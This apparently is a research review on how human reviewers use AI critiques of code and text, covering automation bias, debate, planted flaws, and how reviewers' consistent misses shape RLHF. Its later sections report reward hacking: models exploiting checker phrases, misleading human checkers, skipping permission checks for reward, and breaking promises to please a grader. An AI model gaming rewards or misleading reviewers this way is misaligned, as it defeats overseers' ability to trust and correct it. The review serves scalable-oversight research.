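Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of delaying an AI's advice. They analysed answers from 199 people who looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call these delays cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before they accept advice.

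| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion delayed | 57% | 27% |

The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly. Together they recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, though, so participants must have used the correct suggestions less.

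When the AI was wrong, it always overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, which participants could see in the photo, so the experiment comes close to testing omissions. But the AI always suggested a different ingredient instead, which might look wrong to participants, whereas a critique that misses a flaw has nothing in the flaw's place for a reviewer to question.

Asking reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the AI's output may affect specialists less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. Those who saw the output from the start reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first.

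The most relevant results on omissions concern findings on which radiologists rarely disagree. When the AI missed such a finding, radiologists who made their diagnosis before seeing the AI's reported it 75% of the time, and those who saw the AI's first reported it 73% of the time. The AI missed only about 16 of the 91 findings in the full set of images, so even a large difference could have gone undetected.

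Diagnosing first also made the AI less useful. Those radiologists changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with its flags, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Reviewers of critiques may be more willing to use what the critic found, because they can add a flaw to their list without withdrawing anything they wrote. A review form could also require reviewers to answer each of the critic's comments.

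The results for bowel scans are more encouraging. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) reports data from 16 experienced radiologists who looked for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Each radiologist read the same 102 patients' scans in three ways, at least a month apart and in random order.

| | Polyps found, out of 132 | Patients with polyps identified | Patients without polyps cleared |
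|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 30.3% | 57.5% | 91.0% |
| Marks shown from the start | 34.4% | 62.1% | 88.3% |
| Marks shown after the radiologist's own search | 37.5% | 64.4% | 89.0% |

Showing radiologists the marks after their own search added 7.2 points to what they found alone. If the marks helped as much when shown from the start, seeing them early lowered the radiologists' own detection by about 3 points, or a tenth of the polyps they would have found themselves. However, these totals combine marked and unmarked polyps, so the radiologists may instead have accepted more of the correct marks when they saw them second. A difference this small could also be due to chance. Kunar's students also missed fewer cancers when they searched a mammogram before the marks appeared, which is some further evidence for showing the marks second.

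Reviewers take longer when they search for errors themselves before reading the model's critique. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists needed 9.1 minutes to read a lung scan alone and 7.2 minutes when they started from a radiographer's marks, and they found more nodules with the marks. Searching before seeing the marks would remove most or all of that time saving.

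Estimates of the extra time vary. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of software that marks lung nodules. Compared with reading alone, seeing the marks after a first unaided reading added about 78 seconds per case, and seeing them from the start saved about 11 seconds, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect. A guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, cites several studies in which showing the marks from the start was faster, with only minimally poorer performance. In the veterinary experiment, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

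In Tufano's experiment, an unaided review took 42 minutes and a review that started from GPT-4's comments took 56. If a reviewer finished an unaided review and then spent three minutes on each of nine comments, the total would be 69 minutes. That is 13 minutes longer than starting from the comments, but the reviewer would find up to 21 percentage points more of the seeded flaws, which seems worthwhile for important code.

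Another version reverses the order but keeps a separate search. The trial protocol *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography* describes a procedure in which radiologists check the software's marks first, then quickly search the unmarked parts of the colon for larger growths. The second search targets omissions directly, and the procedure's designers expected it to be faster than doing a full search and then checking the marks. For code, a reviewer could check the critique's comments and then sign off each file that has none. But a reviewer who has already read the critique may treat this second search as a formality.

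Reviewers can also decide what matters before they see any machine output. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* proposes that experts write down the information a good answer must contain, and that a model then search the answers for each item. It argues that people who correct a model's scores tend to approve them blindly, while people who grade long answers from scratch find the work slow and judge inconsistently. A code reviewer could similarly write "handles an empty file" and "checks permission before deleting" before opening the critique, then ask the critic about each. This would catch some flaws the critic might not have raised, but only those the reviewer thinks of in advance, and the critic could still answer wrongly.

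### Arguments for both sides

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes and important omissions. The proposal depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

In early studies, debate helped judges more consistently when the debaters could draw on a text hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a hidden story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Khan and colleagues also hid the text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but used language models as debaters. Human judges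 scored 88% with debate and 60% without it. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used models as judges. When there was no hidden text, these judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Reviewers of critiques can usually read the whole output, so the studies with hidden texts may overstate how much debate would help them.

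Newer studies test people who start with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged claims about the subject before and after three rounds of questioning either two debating models or a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for a randomly assigned side.

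| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two models argued opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

(The last two rows combine subgroups that Rahman and colleagues reported separately.)

A wrong adviser did a lot of damage, and a debate avoided it. But people did much better with a right adviser than with a debate. On these figures, a single adviser who is right 70% of the time would serve people about as well as a debate, and a more reliable one would serve them better:

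0.70 × 84 + 0.30 × 37 = 70

This is only a rough threshold, because the adviser argued hard for whichever side it was assigned. A model giving its own honest answer might persuade people less when it is wrong. Still, the threshold fits the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which the model was right three times in four and arguments for both answers brought no clear overall gain. Debate may be most useful when nobody knows how reliable the model is, or when the model might be trying to mislead.

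In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge either judged only one debate or questioned only one adviser.

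Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. The debate group started well below the other, which left it more room to improve, and its final score is not clearly above the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement when they combined the separate judgements of small groups. The accuracy of a vote that gave more weight to confident people rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added no further improvement. This is a reason to have several reviewers assess a critique separately before they discuss it, though doing so takes several times as much reviewer time.

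Jain and colleagues included a simple form of debate among their nine kinds of help. Raters saw two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was not. They showed no sign of over-reliance, but their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% of unaided raters. The raters who saw both fact-checks may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other kind of help. The researchers had also not trained the checker to argue for a given side.

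None of these experiments measured whether a judge notices a problem that neither debater mentions. If both debaters are copies of the same model, as in the study with Claude Opus 4.5, they probably tend to overlook the same things. Researchers could test whether debate helps with omissions by having a second model look for flaws that the first critic missed, then counting how many flaws reviewers find that neither model listed. The second model would probably lengthen the list of flaws, but a longer list could also make reviewers more confident that it is complete.

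### Planting flaws on purpose

Airport security uses a method called threat image projection. Software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners get regular practice at finding rare targets, and their employer learns how often they miss them.

Laboratory experiments support the idea. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Several failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the improvement lasted when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The researchers concluded that rarity had made people less willing to report a target, not less able to see one. Reducing misses is therefore likely to increase false alarms.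 Al-Bazzaz and colleagues raise a similar possibility in radiology, where a list of images with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously change how readily a radiologist reports one.

People who review critiques normally get no feedback on the flaws they miss. Planted flaws could provide this feedback, which probably helped people keep searching in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. For this purpose, the planted flaw must be one that the critique does not mention. A developer could ensure this by running the critic first and inserting the flaw afterwards, but such flaws might be easier to spot than those the critic actually misses. Bugs that the critic missed in the past and someone later found would be more realistic.

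With about 100 of the same planted flaws, an organisation could also estimate u to within roughly 10 percentage points. If one review in ten contained a planted flaw, each member of a team of 20 would need to complete 50 reviews to reach that number. To detect automation bias, the organisation would also need unaided reviewers to look for the same flaws.

Planted flaws take time to write and find, and someone must make sure they never reach the finished product. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted flaws without getting better at finding real ones. No one seems to have published an experiment that uses the method with model-written critiques.

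### Training people on the machine's failures

Showing reviewers a critic's failures during training takes less effort than doing so once they have started reviewing. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of training in their 2008 experiment with 24 people and a simulated plant. Everyone learned that the diagnostic aid could fail, but only half met wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but their checking was still incomplete. Following a wrong diagnosis was associated with especially poor checking.

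This result concerns wrong claims, and training may help less with omissions. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second reviewer who starts from the same critique may not help much.

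The difference makes sense if people use the training to decide when to doubt a comment they are reading. Reviewers who are warned that the critic exaggerates problems with file handling know which comments to question, but those warned that it misses some bugs have little idea where to look. More specific training might work better, such as showing reviewers twenty programs in which the critic overlooked a missing permission check, but this is untested.

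### Accountability and pay

Holding people responsible for the result can reduce both kinds of error, at least in the laboratory. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students in a simulated cockpit that they would have to justify their performance. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Similar instructions did not significantly help the airline pilots, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible.

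The bias probably depends partly on what reviewers have to justify. If a manager asks only why they rejected a comment, they have a reason to accept comments. Also asking how they checked the files without comments gives them a reason to search those files. Recording which files each reviewer opened would make that question easier to ask, but some reviewers might then open files just to leave a record.

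Paying raters for accuracy had a limited effect in the fact-checking study. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their judgements right. With the bonus, unaided raters were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the checker got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. But raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, the amount of money at stake did affect over-reliance, possibly because a maze has a definite solution that effort will reveal. Someone who works harder on a disputed fact may spend the extra time reading a persuasive but wrong explanation.

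### Questions that force reflection

Reviewers may also search more if they have to answer a question before they approve an output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared such questions in an experiment with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. A second group considered how the result would change if one step of the plan were different, a third did both, and a control group answered no questions.

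The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question did not help further and may have done harm. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both kinds and tended to find the "what if" questions more helpful, so an organisation that chose by popularity could pick the less effective kind. Similarly, the more people in the meal experiment trusted the AI and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

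Ghosh and colleagues measured over-reliance on the AI's plans and drafts, not whether people found a problem the AI had missed. Still, to answer a question about assumptions, people must think of something that is not written down, as a reviewer must to find a flaw missing from a critique. Reviewers could use a form to list the parts of the program the critic did not comment on and state what would have to be true for those parts to be safe. This would take a minute or two, far less than a full search, but would help only if it led the reviewer back to the code.

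## What happens when the reviewers' judgements are used to train models?

A model trained on people's judgements learns to produce whatever they approve, including flaws they consistently miss. Critiques should reduce the number of flawed answers that reviewers approve, but the flaws that still pass may mostly be the kinds the critic misses, and training would then reward them. In experiments with automated checkers, consistent errors of this sort often did far more damage than random ones. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training one model on judgements made with critiques and another on judgements made without them.

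### Random errors and consistent ones

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the main model to score well on it. Suppose reviewers miss half of all bugs at random. Over thousands of ratings, the reward model learns that people approve buggy programs half as often as correct ones, so the main model still scores higher by writing correct programs. But if reviewers always miss one kind of bug, the reward model learns to rate programs with that bug as highly as correct ones, and more ratings from the same reviewers won't change that.

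Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automated checkers, such as unit tests and models that grade answers. When errors are random, the difference in average reward between a correct and a wrong answer is

J = 1 − p − n

where p is the share of wrong answers that pass and n is the share of correct answers that fail. Reviewers who miss half of all flaws and raise no false alarms have a J of 0.5. Theory predicts slower learning in the right direction if J is above zero, and learning in the wrong direction if it is below. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, against 76% with correct rewards. Tolerance varies, though. A model from another family collapsed when they reversed 30%.

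Consistent errors differ from random ones because a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker whose errors they controlled. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker passed every answer containing "Certainly", one model learned to include the word and stopped improving at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something resembling Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

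Egashira and colleagues ran another test that is closer to the case of critiques. They took a checker that passed wrong answers near the right one, whether too high or too low, and changed it to pass only those on one side. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but models trained with it did worse, apparently because it pushed them towards answers that were consistently wrong in that direction.

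The arithmetic task was simple and the researchers invented the errors, so the effect may be smaller in real training. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of programming tests with natural gaps, in which the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. Training reinforces a flaw only if the model produces it often enough and the flaw increases its reward enough.

### An example with two kinds of flaw

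Suppose a model writes 100 programs, each with one flaw. Sixty have type A flaws, such as crashes on unusual input, and the critic flags 90% of these. The other 40 have type B flaws, such as missing permission checks, and the critic flags only 10% of them. Unaided reviewers catch half of each type. Reviewers with critiques accept every correct flag and find a share u of the flaws the critic missed.

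| Reviewers | Type A flaws that pass | Type B flaws that pass | All flaws that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| With critiques, u = 0 | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| With critiques, u = 15% | 5.1 | 30.6 | 35.7 |
| With critiques, u = 30% | 4.2 | 25.2 | 29.4 |
| With critiques, u = 50% | 3 | 18 | 21 |

A u of 15% is near the low end of the estimate for developers who started from GPT-4's comments. At that level, the critic misses 6 type A flaws and 36 type B flaws, and reviewers also miss 85% of each group. The total number of flaws that pass falls from 50 to 35.7, but the number of type B flaws that pass rises by half.

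Type B flaws become rarer than they are without critiques only if u exceeds 44%, since 36 × (1 − 0.44) is about 20. Reviewers would have to search almost as well as they do alone.

Two reviewers who share a critique do worse than two without one, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-4's comments. If either reviewer can reject a program, about 30 of the 100 flawed programs pass when the reviewers see critiques and u is 15%, compared with 25 when they see no critiques.

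If a reward model learned these pass rates accurately, it would give the following average scores:

| Program | Reward without critiques | Reward with critiques (u = 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Type A flaw | 0.5 | 0.085 |
| Type B flaw | 0.5 | 0.765 |

A correct program still earns the highest reward, so training favors correct programs when the model can easily write them. The problem arises when a correct program is hard to write. Suppose a program crashes whenever a user lacks permission to open a file. Handling the error properly would raise the reward by 0.915, but removing the permission check would also stop the crash and raise the reward by 0.68. Without critiques, removing the check would not raise the reward.

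Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above average. If three attempts crash and the fourth skips the permission check, training will probably reinforce the fourth. Once about 21 of the 60 type A flaws became type B flaws, as many flawed programs would pass with critiques as in the original 50.

The example makes several assumptions. Reviewers never reject a correct program, and they are equally good at finding both types among the flaws the critic missed. More importantly, unaided reviewers are much better than the critic at finding type B flaws. If they caught only 20% of these flaws instead of half, 32 would pass without critiques and 30.6 with them, so critiques would help slightly with both types. Critiques make a type of flaw more likely to pass only if

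r + (1 − r) × u < h

where r is the critic's recall for that type and h is the unaided rate. The flaws to worry about are therefore those that people find fairly well alone and critics find badly.

False alarms can affect training too. If a critic keeps objecting to a safe way of opening files and reviewers accept the objection, the model will learn to avoid that method. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese. Its arithmetic still improved, but later. A consistent false alarm may therefore do less harm than a consistent miss, unless it rules out every good answer.

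### Why would a critic share the author's blind spots?

The example matters more when the critic tends to miss the same flaws that the author tends to produce. This can happen when developers build both from the same model, as they often do. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them. They saw an advantage in this, since the critic should be able to recognise any mistake that the author can. But the critic probably also misses mistakes that the author can't recognise. If the author treats a function as checking permissions when it doesn't, a critic built from the same model is likely to do the same.

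A critic can also detect a flaw without stating it. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure the gap between detecting and stating flaws by having a model write two answers to a question and comparing two ways of picking the better one. In one, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the flaw was. The gap is the difference in quality between the answers picked by each method. If the answers picked by score are better, the model may be detecting problems that its critiques don't convey.

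For summaries, the scores picked better answers than the critiques did, by about the same margin for small and large models. On simpler tasks with known answers, the scores did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The critiques showed no clear sign of catching up as models grew.

The gap is hard to interpret because a model might score a summary poorly after recognising the style of a careless writer, without detecting any particular flaw. People also judged the quality of the summaries, which Saunders and colleagues warn is especially problematic if they miss flaws "in systematic ways". The models are from 2022, and larger ones were better at criticising their own answers even though those answers were harder to criticise. Still, training a critic only to state the flaws it detects would not help with flaws that neither it nor the author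 can detect.

CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT it reviewed started from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of training. McAleese and colleagues assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to better models, but acknowledged that this could be wrong. Critic models may remove some human biases and add others, and "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance".

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make a broader argument about a plan to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. Errors in this research are likely to be correlated because the agents share weights, training data and training methods, and the human reviewers share biases of their own. Training the agents for human approval would also leave mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

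Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even if each paper is reasonable given its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue this point but do not measure how correlated such errors are. A similar argument applies to critiques, because a hundred programs that passed review with the same critic could all contain the same flaw.

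### Models trained for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training models for human approval can raise approval with little or no gain in correctness. They had people check answers that two small models, now long out of date, gave before and after training. The checkers had no critiques to work from, and had three minutes for each question about a long text and ten minutes for each program.

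| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

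In the programming experiment, the checkers' limited testing shaped what the model learned. Checkers in a trial run had typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test that checkers wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. The programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that checkers looked for first.

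Checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's answers improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the gap between what the reward measured and what the researchers wanted. A critic that ran more complicated tests might have closed this gap but left others.

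Later studies found similar effects with AI judges in place of people. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, but there was no such trend with a strong judge. In another study, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two. A better critic could therefore reduce the problem, and some blind spots may be too hard for a model to discover.

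A model can repeat a flaw that it produced by chance and reviewers missed, but a model that reasons about what its grader rewards might look for such flaws deliberately. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training encourages this. They took early and late checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences.

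Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the trend varied in strength. Publicly released models normally go through safety training, so they may behave differently.

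The experiment used automated graders rather than human reviewers with critiques. But a model that has learned to pursue approval and can predict what a critic will miss does not have to find the weak spot by chance. It might predict this quite well if it shares most of its training with the critic. During training, such a model could look just like one that tries to do what its developers intended, because both earn high rewards whenever the reviewers judge correctly.

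### Could different critics or seeded flaws help?

Using a critic from another company may be only a limited remedy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same questions. On one dataset, the average correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. It was only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

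Some of the errors that leading models share may be mistakes in the answer key, which would count against every accurate judge at once. Other work still points to substantial overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. The standard formula for how many independent judges such a panel is worth gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

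All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

A weaker but different critic may therefore be more useful than a second strong one. Reviewers can combine critiques by keeping every valid comment. In a vote, however, adding weak judges can make the result less accurate. On the same dataset, Hossain and colleagues found that a majority vote of three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a larger panel that mixed strong and weak models.

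Suppose we add a second critic to the earlier example, and it flags only 30% of type A flaws and 40% of type B flaws, independently of the original critic. If u stays at 15%, about 18 type B flaws pass instead of 30.6, fewer than the 20 that pass without critiques. The total number of flaws that pass falls to about 22. But reviewers would have a longer list to check, which could lower u.

Training a critic on deliberately inserted flaws is another way to make its errors less like the author's. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from programs in which contractors had inserted bugs, so raters knew of at least one real bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. A developer who discovers that a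 critic rarely notices missing permission checks could remove hundreds of these checks from programs and train the critic to notice they are missing. However, people can only insert flaws they think of, and McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes models make naturally.

Fixing known weaknesses may also leave others undiscovered. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that passed bad answers if they contained certain meaningless phrases. Retraining it on those phrases cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses those passes had caused. A new search then found other phrases that fooled retrained judges about 9% to 31% of the time.

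Developers could instead have experts check some answers thoroughly. Egashira and colleagues tested something similar by switching regularly between the faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker in one step in ten was mostly enough when the faulty checker had only stopped the model from improving. When the faulty checker had caused a collapse, they needed the perfect one in every other step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct answers.

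That is a lot of expert time. If experts checked a random tenth of the programs in the earlier example and caught every flaw, the average reward for a type B flaw would fall only from 0.765 to about 0.69. Checking a well-chosen tenth might lower it more. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer. Correct labels for 20% of problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

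Theorists have also looked for methods that tolerate some consistent errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a form of debate in which a model can win only with an argument that holds up even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. A commenter asks how anyone could check that the share is small enough when many questions have no known right answer. Seeded flaws could give an estimate, but only for the kinds of flaw people think to insert.

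### The comparison nobody has run

Saunders and colleagues suggested training a model on assisted judgements as a possible next step. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test of critiques would compare models trained with and without them, but that this was too expensive. No published study seems to have made the comparison since.

Researchers could run a cheaper version based on the method that Wen and colleagues used for programming. They could measure how often real reviewers catch each kind of bug, with and without critiques, and build an automated reward that reproduces the catch rates for each condition. They could then train a model on each reward and count the remaining bugs of each kind with thorough hidden tests. If the concern is right, the model trained on the reward for assisted review would make fewer mistakes of the kinds the critic catches and more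 of the kinds it misses. Real reviewers would still have to check the final programs, because their u might change as the bugs did.
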